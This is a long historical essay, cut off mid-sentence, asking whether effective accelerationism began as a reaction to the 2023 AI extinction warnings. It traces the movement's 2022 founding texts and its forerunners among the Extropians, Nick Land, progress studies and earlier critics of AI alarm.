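# Did effective accelerationism react to alarm about AI, or did it come first?

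## The question, the people and the dates

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement whose supporters want the fastest possible technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence. A few pseudonymous Twitter users named it at the end of May 2022. Between March and May 2023, prominent scientists, executives and writers publicly warned that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. The movement also became much better known that year, and some of its supporters later took the cause into politics. People who worry about AI have argued ever since about whether the warnings caused the opposition.

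Those who think effective accelerationism (e/acc) was a reaction to alarm about AI have a plausible account. For years only a small circle discussed the danger of superintelligent machines, and most engineers and investors could ignore it. Then in the spring of 2023 famous people asked governments to stop companies from training their next models, and a writer in TIME wanted states to be ready to bomb data centres. Anyone who built AI, invested in it or disliked regulation suddenly had something to lose, and could adopt a half-joking label already in use on Twitter. On this view, the people who raised the alarm created their own opposition, and should count it among the drawbacks of raising the alarm. Nadia Asparouhova's essay *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, comes close to this view. She writes that e/acc's supporters are reacting to the odd sight of technology leaders worrying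 about their own work. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo also lists an accelerationist movement among the backlashes to AI safety, though he blames the appearance of seeking power more than alarm itself.

The rival account starts from interests and beliefs that people would have had without any open letter. AI companies stood to make a great deal of money and would have fought expensive rules whoever proposed them. Libertarians already disliked regulation, and many technologists resented the techlash, the turn of press, public and politicians against their industry from about 2016. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mike Levine argued that any power-seeking by AI safety advocates "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there". One of e/acc's founders, who posts as bayeslord, made a similar point in a live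 audio conversation on Twitter, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Bayeslord said the "latent beliefs were already there in a lot of people" and that the founders had only put a label on them. Asparouhova supplies evidence for this account too. Many of the technologists who took up e/acc did not work on AI, so a quarrel over AI safety cannot be the only thing that drew them.

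### Who the parties are

DT Next's *The Automation Race*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from December 2023, describes e/acc as a loosely organised group that wants AI to advance with "no guardrails or gatekeepers". Its best-known founder posted as Beff Jezos. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The founders argue partly from thermodynamics and partly from faith in markets. The name joins "effective altruism" to "accelerationism", an older body of theory about speeding up capitalism and technology. Verdon says in the diyhpl.us transcript that the group chose it to troll effective altruists a bit. Supporters call their opponents "doomers" and "decels" (short for decelerationists). Not all of them dismiss safety work. The New Atlantis quotes one, bayeslord, who called reliability engineering "valuable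 work" but also wanted "the apocalyptoids" to lose. The e/acc label has since faded, and *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, judges the movement "for the most part, dead".

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, using evidence and reasoning to work out how. It matters here mainly because it paid for a large part of the work on AI risk. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account, puts the total at half a billion dollars since 2014, most of it from the funder Open Philanthropy, for work on "existential" risk, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, recounts how the pandemic made EA's warnings about global catastrophes look prescient, a book launch put the movement on the cover of TIME,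 and then the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, claimed to act on EA principles and had begun to fund major EA projects. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Many outsiders first heard of EA through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall, according to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, so some of the people who took up a label that mocks EA in 2023 may have been thinking more about fraud than about extinction.

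AI safety is a research field, and a community around it, that aims to prevent serious harm from AI. Much of its work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly all mental tasks, and how to make such a system do what people want. The field is much older than the alarm about AI. Asparouhova traces it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which turned to these risks in 2005, and to the blogs and forums of the "rationalists", an online community devoted to clear thinking. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, gives more credit to longtermists, people who put great moral weight on the far future. For most of its history, the field deliberately avoided attention. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*,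 its members feared that publicity would set off the race they wanted to prevent. The big exception was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

EA and AI safety overlap without being the same thing, and many of the people who joined the warnings of 2023 belonged to neither.

### The warnings of 2023

| Date | Event | Days after e/acc's naming |
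|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | Founders name e/acc on Twitter and Substack | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 183 |
| 22 March 2023 (date on the letter) | Future of Life Institute's pause letter | 295 |
| 29 March 2023 | Yudkowsky's article in TIME | 302 |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction | 364 |

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found. Its signers asked all AI labs to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signers also asked for new regulators, tracking of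 large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

The request was narrower than its reputation suggests. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) says that it does not call for a pause on AI development in general, and the institute repeated the point nine days later in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter, which comes closest when it asks whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, also signed. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

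Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME, he predicted that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap computing power, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the states in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

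Of the three documents, this one gave critics the most to attack, and they responded quickly. On 30 March Yudkowsky was already rebuking libertarians who had quoted him as calling for violence, and on 31 March he also denied proposing nuclear first strikes. These critics may have had no connection to e/acc, but their speed fits the idea that some hostility already existed.

The third document is a single sentence, whose signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, a law or a new agency. According to the web page for Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the non-profit wanted to make such fears easier to voice and show how many experts share them. The statement drew its force from its signers. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 on the day, including Sam Altman of OpenAI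 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta did not. Now that the heads of the leading labs had joined the alarmed, opponents could make a different complaint, that big companies were courting regulators to protect their own position, which Asparouhova also records.

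### What the order of events can decide

The date of e/acc's naming is fairly certain. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the earliest known references to a Substack newsletter and tweets from 31 May 2022, and further tweets from 1 June. The date of the pause letter is less certain. It is dated 22 March 2023, but Yudkowsky described it on 29 March as "published today", and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) also gives the 29th as the day Bengio signed. Most readers probably saw the letter about a week after its printed date, which widens the gap between e/acc's naming and the letter from 295 days to 302.

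The founders named e/acc six months before ChatGPT was released and nearly ten months before the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they cannot have been responding to the alarm of 2023. The claim that that year's extinction warnings created the movement is wrong if taken literally.

This only partly settles the question, because "created" can refer to three different events. The first is the movement's origin, when a few people named it and wrote its first texts over some weeks in mid-2022. The second is its growth, as the label and the ideas spread to people who had never met the founders. The third is its organisation, when it moved from posting to politics, with money, staff and demands on lawmakers. The people who founded the movement, those who joined it and those who later paid for its lobbying may have had different reasons.

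"The warnings" is an equally loose phrase. It can mean the public alarm of 2023, or the warnings that people in technical and EA circles had been giving each other, and occasionally a wider public, since long before ChatGPT. The founders clearly knew of the earlier warnings. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord posted on 10 July 2022, offers counter-arguments to "AGI alarmists" and complains of "anti-AGI factions of EA". In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale says Verdon started e/acc to counter "the degrowth and doomer movements". So e/acc could have been a reaction to the earlier warnings, but not to the 2023 alarm, which came after its founding. The dates don't show whether those warnings were the reason for the founding or one of several irritants. Lonsdale also names degrowth, the idea that rich economies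 should shrink.

Two waves of warning and three possible effects make six separate claims.

| | Origin (mid-2022) | Growth (above all 2023) | Organisation (from 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier warnings** | Possible: they came first, and the founders knew them | Possible, directly or by feeding the 2023 alarm | Possible, at a further remove |
| **The 2023 alarm** | Impossible: about ten months too late | Possible, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 are rival causes | Possible, but AI bills and commercial interests are rival causes |

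The growth column is the hardest to interpret. ChatGPT brought AI to everyone's attention, which alone would have won a larger audience for both people who feared the technology and people who loved it, so both groups could have grown without one causing the other to grow. Some of the growth also came too early for the alarm to explain. In the diyhpl.us transcript, dated 3 March 2023, before the pause letter, bayeslord already describes the label as having gone viral, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls himself "an un-ironic accelerationist". As a founder, bayeslord may have exaggerated, and the 2022 tweets that Know Your Meme picks out drew only a couple of hundred likes each, but the movement already had some support. Better evidence that the alarm caused growth would be a jump in support after the letter that ChatGPT's popularity does not account for, or newcomers who name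 the warnings as their reason for joining.

The claim that the opposition was "always latently there" does not rule out backlash either. Backlash means opposition that would not have arisen, or would have been weaker, without the thing it opposes. If the warnings turned a scattered dislike of regulation into an organised force sooner than would otherwise have happened, that is backlash even if the dislike is old. Levine concedes that much with the words "activated and organized". Denying any backlash would require showing that the opposition would have been just as strong, just as soon, if nobody had raised the alarm.

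For someone deciding whether to speak up about a danger, it matters which of the six claims are true. If the 2023 alarm swelled the movement, then publicity can strengthen the opposition, and a campaigner could avoid this by keeping quiet. If the earlier warnings provoked the founding, keeping quiet offers less protection than it seems to, since much of the AI safety community had been trying to do that and had still acquired an enemy. And if the movement's political turn was mainly a response to particular bills, the backlash comes from asking for laws, which people can do without mentioning extinction.

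## Pro-technology movements and pushback against AI warnings before 2022

Hostility to AI warnings was already visible before 2023. At least three earlier public warnings about AI met open opposition, and people had organised to speed up technology for more than thirty years before the founders named e/acc. But most of the older movements opposed environmental regulators, the academic left, or journalists who had turned against Silicon Valley, rather than people warning about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would later call in TIME for a worldwide halt, was himself one of the most impatient accelerationists of 2000.

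### The Extropians and Bill Joy

The philosopher Max More and his associates started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the Extropy Institute grew out of it. Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing and death. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. More's seven principles for increasing it included "perpetual progress", self-transformation, optimism and an open society. He wanted science to "accelerate our move from human to a transhuman or posthuman condition". He opposed restraints on economic growth, religious objections to altering human nature, and "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts".

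More, however, favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and wrote that Extropians did not pursue technological advance for its own sake. An earlier version of the principles had included "boundless expansion". In October 2000 More told the Extropians' mailing list that many people had taken the phrase to mean growth for growth's sake, as if the plan were to "pave over the universe". E/acc's supporters hope that civilisation will use ever more energy, so they would object less to that image.

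In 2000 the Extropians faced a warning about extinction from Bill Joy, whom they had thought of as one of their own. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer company. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned the readers of Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant that the world should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

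The Extropians reacted to Joy's article before some of them had read it. By 14 March a member of their list had called it "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and said it was sad to see such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. More replied the same day that he had not read it yet. He had read it by May, when he wrote Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a long rebuttal that gave two reasons for rejecting Joy's remedy.

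More's first argument was that relinquishment could not work. Six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. If only the responsible countries held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the most powerful tools to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies had to speed up and build defences as they went.

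His other reason was ethical. Billions of people were ill, hungry or dying of old age, and the technologies that Joy feared might help them. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity", one person at a time. He compared Joy's reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief might lose them eternity. An enormous possible loss justifies a precaution only if the precaution is effective and requires little sacrifice, and More thought relinquishment met neither condition. He went further, writing that even if relinquishment improved the odds of human survival, it would not necessarily be the most ethical choice, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to transcend human limits above mere survival.

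Most of these arguments reappeared in the AI debate of 2023, including the race against worse actors, the lives lost to delay, and the charge that fearful people overlook benefits. But More also granted that a runaway superintelligence was a real danger. He wanted "preventative measures against rogue AIs" and more thought about how to limit such systems.

On 18 May the institute turned the essay into a campaign. More (2000) announced in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*, that Kurzweil, the artist Natasha Vita-More and "a growing roster of transhumanist thinkers" had joined the rebuttal. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, took a milder position than More, arguing that the technologies were inevitable and recommending ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Objections also came from outside transhumanism. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to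 Bill Joy* quotes parts of a reply by the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who doubted that faster chips would become smarter ones. He also thought that people who could not say whether cars had been good for society should not decide in advance which inventions to forgo.

The Extropians had been publishing for twelve years when Joy's article appeared. Within about two months, it had given them an opponent, a reason to write to the press and some allies. A warning about extinction, including from AI, had activated an existing pro-technology group, which is roughly what Mike Levine says happened again in the 2020s.

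### A rule against precaution

The Extropians' more lasting contribution was aimed at environmental policy. The precautionary principle, found in many treaties and regulations, is the idea that governments may act against a possible harm before scientists have proved cause and effect. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version covers only "serious or irreversible damage" and calls for cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists drew up later in the decade, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

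Max More drafted *The Proactionary Principle* as an alternative to the precautionary principle after an online summit that the Extropy Institute held in 2004. It starts from the freedom to innovate and shifts the burden of proof to anyone who proposes a restriction. Under it, decision-makers should count the benefits a restriction would forgo as well as the harms it would prevent. They should treat man-made risks no more harshly than natural ones, and restrict an activity only in proportion to the likely damage. More thought the precautionary principle failed mainly because its users imagined the worst that could come of acting and ignored the harm of holding back. He argued that rules that slow economic growth keep people poorer, and that poorer people are less healthy. If earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, he wrote, there would have been no chlorinated water,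 electricity or X-rays.

Max More made the precautionary principle easier to attack by quoting, without attribution, a version that barred any technology until someone proved it harmless. The Rio Declaration's version is far weaker. More did distinguish weak versions from strong ones, over several paragraphs, before declaring all of them inadequate.

More's draft does not mention artificial intelligence. Its examples are pesticides, genetically modified crops, medical biotechnology and a growth regulator for apples. His rules conflict when applied to extinction by AI. In the revision of July 2005, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More told decision-makers to deal with "known and proven threats" before hypothetical ones, which would give low priority to a danger that nobody has yet seen. But he also allowed restrictions where a harm is both reasonably likely and severe, and gave irreversible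 harms priority over temporary ones. These rules could justify strict controls on AI if the chance of extinction were one in ten but not if it were one in a million, and they don't help settle which estimate is right.

The idea spread beyond the Extropians. A blogger at the economics site Econlib (2007) praised More's essay and highlighted its rule about proven threats. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, reworked the principle on his blog The Technium, where he stressed that doing nothing also has downsides, especially when everything else is changing fast.

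### Yudkowsky as an accelerationist

Yudkowsky belonged to the same circle. In a 1998 post to the Extropians' list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he described reading a passage by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge about the point at which history passes beyond human understanding. He wrote that he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. On 1 January 2000, aged 20, Yudkowsky told the list that he had published a plan for reaching that point.

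In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed to reach it with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. He aimed for 2010 but would have preferred 2005. He thought no single team could move that fast, so he wanted volunteers to write the core software in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system. Companies would then build an industry on top of it. He was already worried about extinction, but he considered delay dangerous because he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause and a superhuman AI was the best protection.

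He also told fellow enthusiasts to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He said the project could move to Australia or even China if American laws became too inconvenient. He noticed that nobody yet opposed his aims directly, and wanted to keep it that way. He thought the work would be easiest if politicians did not interfere, television ignored the subject and the "citadels of technophobia" worried about something else. He doubted that this could last, because if he and his friends did not spread the idea, somebody else would. AI safety researchers, whose cause was nearly the opposite of his, later faced the same choice between publicizing their ideas and keeping quiet.

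Yudkowsky's optimism rested on a belief about morality, and it faded over several years. According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a later essay criticizing his younger self, he had argued in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, still defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who thinks greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to create it. By the April 2001 revision, he accepted that such minds might have no reason to care about people and might break them up for spare atoms, but he still wrote that perhaps "the superintelligences are right and we are wrong". *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* recounts that in late 2002 he looked back with dismay at his 1997 proposal. He wrote that his "childhood technophilia finally broke" when he understood that nature could kill even careful, well-meaning people who followed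 the rules of science.

Yudkowsky supported technology in general but made an exception for AI, after trying for years to speed up its development. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described growing up on a book by Jerry Pournelle that argued against 1970s predictions of famine and exhausted resources. As a boy, he saw scientists and engineers on one side and, on the other, the sort of people who had once opposed vaccination and steam engines. He became "allergized" to anyone who remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, and suspected them of wanting to regulate it out of existence. At 29, he still thought he had not been far wrong about who the bad guys were. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States each year saved about 5,000 lives but caused at least 20,000 deaths.

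Some of the people who developed the alarmist arguments about AI had first made the accelerationist ones on the same mailing list, so enthusiasm and alarm did not come from separate groups that met in 2023. The earliest warnings also met resistance inside the community, including from him, before outsiders had heard of either side.

### Nick Land and the first accelerationists

The word "accelerationism" came to e/acc from a very different culture, one of French philosophy, cyberpunk novels and dance music. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari described capitalism as dissolving old customs and loyalties more thoroughly than any earlier system. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further in its direction and "accelerate the process".

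Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, built on this in the 1990s with a group of staff and students called the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Land saw capitalism as a self-reinforcing loop. Competition makes firms invest their profits in better machines. These machines make markets faster and better at handling information, and faster markets reward whoever builds the next generation of machines. Land therefore thought capitalism already worked like a self-improving intelligence that nobody controls. He expected the loop to end with artificial intelligence surpassing and eliminating humanity, and did not think this counted against the process.

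Land did not develop these ideas in response to warnings about AI. His opponents were the Marxists and humanists in his own profession, who hoped that people could bring the economy under control. He agreed with later alarmists about where AI might lead, but not about whether anyone should mind. He later argued against AI safety directly in a 2013 blog post, *Against Orthogonality*, which attacked the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. That idea is a main reason for fearing that a brilliant machine might pursue a worthless goal. Land thought that a mind able to improve itself would not keep a goal someone else had given it, and that intelligence pursues more intelligence. By then he was living in China and had become a leading writer of the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement that sought to replace democracies with states run by chief executives.

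The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the term "accelerationism" in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), using it as a criticism. Roger Zelazny had already used the word in his 1967 novel *Lord of Light*. Some of the people Noys might have been criticising adopted the term. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued in their left-wing manifesto, *#Accelerate*, that capitalism had started to hold technology back. They wanted the left to give up its fondness for the small and local and use automation and planning to move beyond capitalism. They accused Nick Land of confusing speed with acceleration, arguing that a society can move faster without getting anywhere new.

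By about 2017, accelerationists on Twitter were using different labels for their factions. Followers of Srnicek and Williams were "l/acc", for left, and Land's right-wing admirers were "r/acc". Those who believed that nobody could steer the process, and that politics was therefore irrelevant, called themselves "u/acc", for unconditional. Far-right extremists also used the word "accelerationism" to mean violence intended to bring about the collapse of society. The label "e/acc", for effective accelerationism, followed in 2022.

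### Stagnation and the techlash

Investors and economists had a more practical complaint, that technology was not moving fast enough. Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) warned that the American economy had reached a plateau. In *Zero to One* (2014), the investor Peter Thiel criticised "indefinite optimism", the expectation of a better future without any particular plan for it. According to Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, Thiel wanted founders to decide what should exist and build it, and was unimpressed by the many start-ups that added a layer of software to an old industry. Thiel did not see AI safety as an enemy at the time, and had been an important early donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

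In a 2019 article in The Atlantic, Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "science of progress", a study of how societies raise their standard of living. A small movement called progress studies formed around the article. Its members, and those of the related "abundance" movement, worked on obstacles to building houses, clean energy and public works, and on better ways to fund research. In April 2020, after the pandemic had exposed shortages of masks, tests and ventilators, Marc Andreessen published *It's Time to Build*. He complained about housing, education and transport as well as medicine, and he blamed inertia, regulatory capture and a lack of will but did not list fear of AI as a cause.

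In Asparouhova's account, the techlash turned this impatience into a grievance. Until 2016 the industry had been popular, and its workers had dismissed complaints about rising rents and shrinking attention spans. After Donald Trump's election, legislators and journalists held technology companies partly responsible for the result, and people who had thought they were improving the world found that much of it resented them. Some felt remorse and took up the ethics of social media. Others went into San Francisco politics or joined the progress movement. Still others read Nick Land and the monarchist blogger Mencius Moldbug, and drifted towards the New Right. Land therefore had readers in Silicon Valley several years before e/acc, many of whom had turned to him because they were disillusioned with liberal institutions.

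### Opposition to AI warnings, 2015 to 2019

Fifteen years after Joy's article, a Washington think tank attacked AI alarm more publicly. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) gave an annual Luddite Award for the worst anti-technology ideas. ITIF (2015) published its ten nominees that December and let the public vote. ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won with 27 percent of the vote.

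The award went to a loose group of scientists and celebrities, of whom ITIF named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither was personally a Luddite, and that few people invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he objected that talk of "summoning the demon", Musk's phrase, would frighten policymakers and the public and so reduce support for research and adoption. Six years before anyone named e/acc, Atkinson wanted people to be "accelerating AI development" instead of spreading fear about the damage it might do. He argued for speed on economic grounds, citing productivity, jobs and wages.

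Gizmodo connected the nomination to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published earlier in 2015. The letter asked for research into making AI safe and beneficial, and its signers could be called Luddites even though it did not ask anyone to stop or slow down. Musk's more colourful remarks may have been the main reason, though, and ITIF applied the label broadly. The other nominees included campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, opponents of genetically modified food and states that had banned red-light cameras. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, which calls the exercise "dumb", notes that the main winners for 2014 were states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF had therefore defended Musk's company a year before it attacked Musk. It consistently disliked anything that might slow technology, and alarm about AI was a new example.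 The vote itself is weak evidence of public feeling, since anyone could take part and nearly three-quarters of the votes went to other nominees.

In 2019 the objections came from AI researchers. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

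Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while preventing others from reproducing its results. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought the research sound but unsurprising, and objected to how the company had presented it to the press. Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, argued in The Gradient that OpenAI should publish the model. He reasoned that people had learned to distrust doctored photographs because image-editing software was everywhere, and would learn to distrust machine-written text in the same way. In August two researchers from Brown University released a replica of the full model, which made OpenAI's withholding of the original largely pointless.

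These critics were defending scientific openness, and several of them cared a good deal about the harms of AI. The dispute was over the danger of people misusing AI, and OpenAI's stated reasons did not include extinction. Nobody in 2019 founded a movement over the critics' complaint that safety talk serves as marketing and keeps powerful models in a few hands. In 2023, people who wanted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, made the same complaint against new rules.

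### What reached e/acc, and the question of timing

Resemblance is easy to find in this history and influence much harder. The table separates the two.

| Forerunner | Documented connection with e/acc | Likeness only |
|---|---|---|
| Extropians | Guillaume Verdon named his company Extropic | More's case that delay costs lives and disarms the responsible |
| Land and the Warwick group | The founders drew on Land in 2022 | None needed |
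| "/acc" factions on Twitter | The form of the name | Left-wing aims, which e/acc did not share |
| Progress studies | None in the founders' own account | Impatience with stagnation and regulation |
| The techlash | Verdon's own story of the founding | The wider mood among technologists |
| ITIF and the GPT-2 critics | None found | The charge that alarm slows useful work |

The documented links between e/acc and earlier movements vary in strength. Lonsdale describes Extropic as a thermal computing start-up, and a physicist who works on heat could have arrived at the name by inverting "entropy". In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a 1990s enthusiast recalls that extropy set his mind on fire, and warmly welcomes e/acc. He could have recognised something familiar in it even if its founders had never read More. The "/acc" suffix is better evidence, because people noticed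 it at the time. The political scientist Samo Burja, quoted in The New Atlantis, responded to the announcement of e/acc by lamenting that accelerationism was now "just a buzzword" and perhaps unavoidable for subcultures on Twitter.

Verdon's own account suggests that e/acc began as a reaction to the techlash. During the pandemic, he and a few other pseudonymous posters, many of them also employees of large technology companies, talked late into the night on Twitter's audio service, tired of their employers' timidity. In March 2023 he recalled that e/acc began among talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy" in a culture that taught them to hate themselves. He wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". He does not mention AI safety in this account. But he gave it about ten months after e/acc began, and a founder has some reason to prefer a story about restoring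 engineers' pride to one about a feud with effective altruists. He and bayeslord were already attacking "AGI alarmists" in July 2022.

E/acc's long ancestry also cannot explain by itself why the movement formed when it did. By May 2022 the Extropians' ideas were 34 years old, Land's were nearly thirty and the techlash was about six, and none of them had produced e/acc before. Still, people could arrive at nearly every part of the accelerationist case without any AI alarm to react against, and most of the forerunners had done so.

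The earlier episodes also don't fit a simple theory of backlash. Warnings in 2000, 2015 and 2019 all drew sharp replies, but none led to a lasting movement against caution about AI. These are only three cases, all far smaller than the 2023 alarm, and they exclude warnings that nobody answered. Still, they suggest that a warning produces lasting opposition only when something else is in place. In 2022 that may have been a network of bored and resentful engineers who had spent the pandemic talking to one another. It may also have been the standing of EA, since the pun in e/acc's name works only for people who have heard of EA and are a little tired of it, and there were not many of them before the 2020s.

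## The founding texts of 2022 and the warnings they answered

E/acc's founders wrote down what they believed and whom they disliked in the movement's first six weeks, from 30 May to 10 July 2022. These texts are better evidence of their motives than the interviews they gave once the movement was famous. Most of what they wrote is about physics and markets, and a reader who had never heard of AI safety could understand it. But at least one founder had picked up a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky's gloomiest work and was answering it around the time the movement got its name.

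### How e/acc got its name

A Twitter user called jayden tagged swarthy, Beff Jezos and bayeslord in a tweet that read "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys, nbd" (no big deal). Within minutes swarthy replied with a name for it, effective accelerationism, and the abbreviation e/acc. The screenshot on Know Your Meme is time-stamped 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022. The friends had evidently been talking already, because Beff Jezos tweeted that day about "our conversation" and its "post-humanist angles", meaning the idea that intelligence could outgrow human bodies.

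Swarthy published a fuller statement on Substack the same day, in ten numbered points. The first was that humanity's overarching goal is to "preserve the light of consciousness", a phrase from a 2018 tweet in which Elon Musk argued for settling other planets. Swarthy then claimed that technology and market forces, together called "technocapital", are growing more powerful and that nobody can stop them. Swarthy ended by defining e/acc as a set of ideas and practices for making a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so that consciousness can flourish in new forms.

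If nobody can stop technocapital, it is unclear why it needs a movement. Swarthy answered, in capital letters, that humans "have agency right now" and can affect when the turning point comes. Swarthy also shared some premises with the AI safety community, warning that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our part of the universe, and that whoever first controls AI will have immense influence over the future of consciousness. Swarthy disagreed with that community only about the remedy, arguing that stalling progress "isn't risk free" either. Because readers might confuse EA with e/acc, the post takes some trouble to distinguish them.

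Beff Jezos was more combative. On 1 June he tweeted that e/acc is what happens when machine-learning engineers "have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the "gatekeepers" of AI's power. He said these would-be gatekeepers should help to "unleash the beast, or get out of the way". He had also posted a grand announcement, which he later admitted to The New Atlantis was a bit of a "shitpost", so his exact wording at this stage may not mean much. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published on 10 July, was the movement's first long argument.

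Later accounts disagree about who started effective accelerationism. Lonsdale credits Verdon (Beff Jezos). Studio Dirt mentions only Beff Jezos's Substack texts, which go back to July 2022, and so gives the impression that the movement began then. But swarthy named the movement and wrote its first statement. The *Notes* refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy", which the Internet Archive saved on 2 June.

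NBC Chicago's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate*, a CNBC report from December 2023, dates Silicon Valley's "e/acc vs. decels" debate to 2021. The reporter gives no evidence for this, and Know Your Meme found no use of the label before 31 May 2022. The report also quotes two sentences from what it calls the first e/acc post. Neither is in the *Notes*, so the reporter was probably quoting swarthy, whose post is from 2022. The 2021 date is wrong for e/acc, but it may be right for the argument about the dangers of AI, which people in Silicon Valley were certainly having that year.

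### From heat to markets

In the *Notes*, a list of about three dozen short points, Beff Jezos and bayeslord try to derive a politics from thermodynamics. They begin with the physicist Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation", which concerns matter that an outside source keeps supplying with energy, such as a puddle that lightning strikes repeatedly.

England built on a 1999 result by the physicist Gavin Crooks about why some events never run backwards. On a billiard table without friction, a film of the moving balls would look just as natural in reverse. On a real table, friction turns the balls' motion into heat, and a reversal would require the atoms in the cloth to kick the balls back to where they started. Crooks put a number on the difference:

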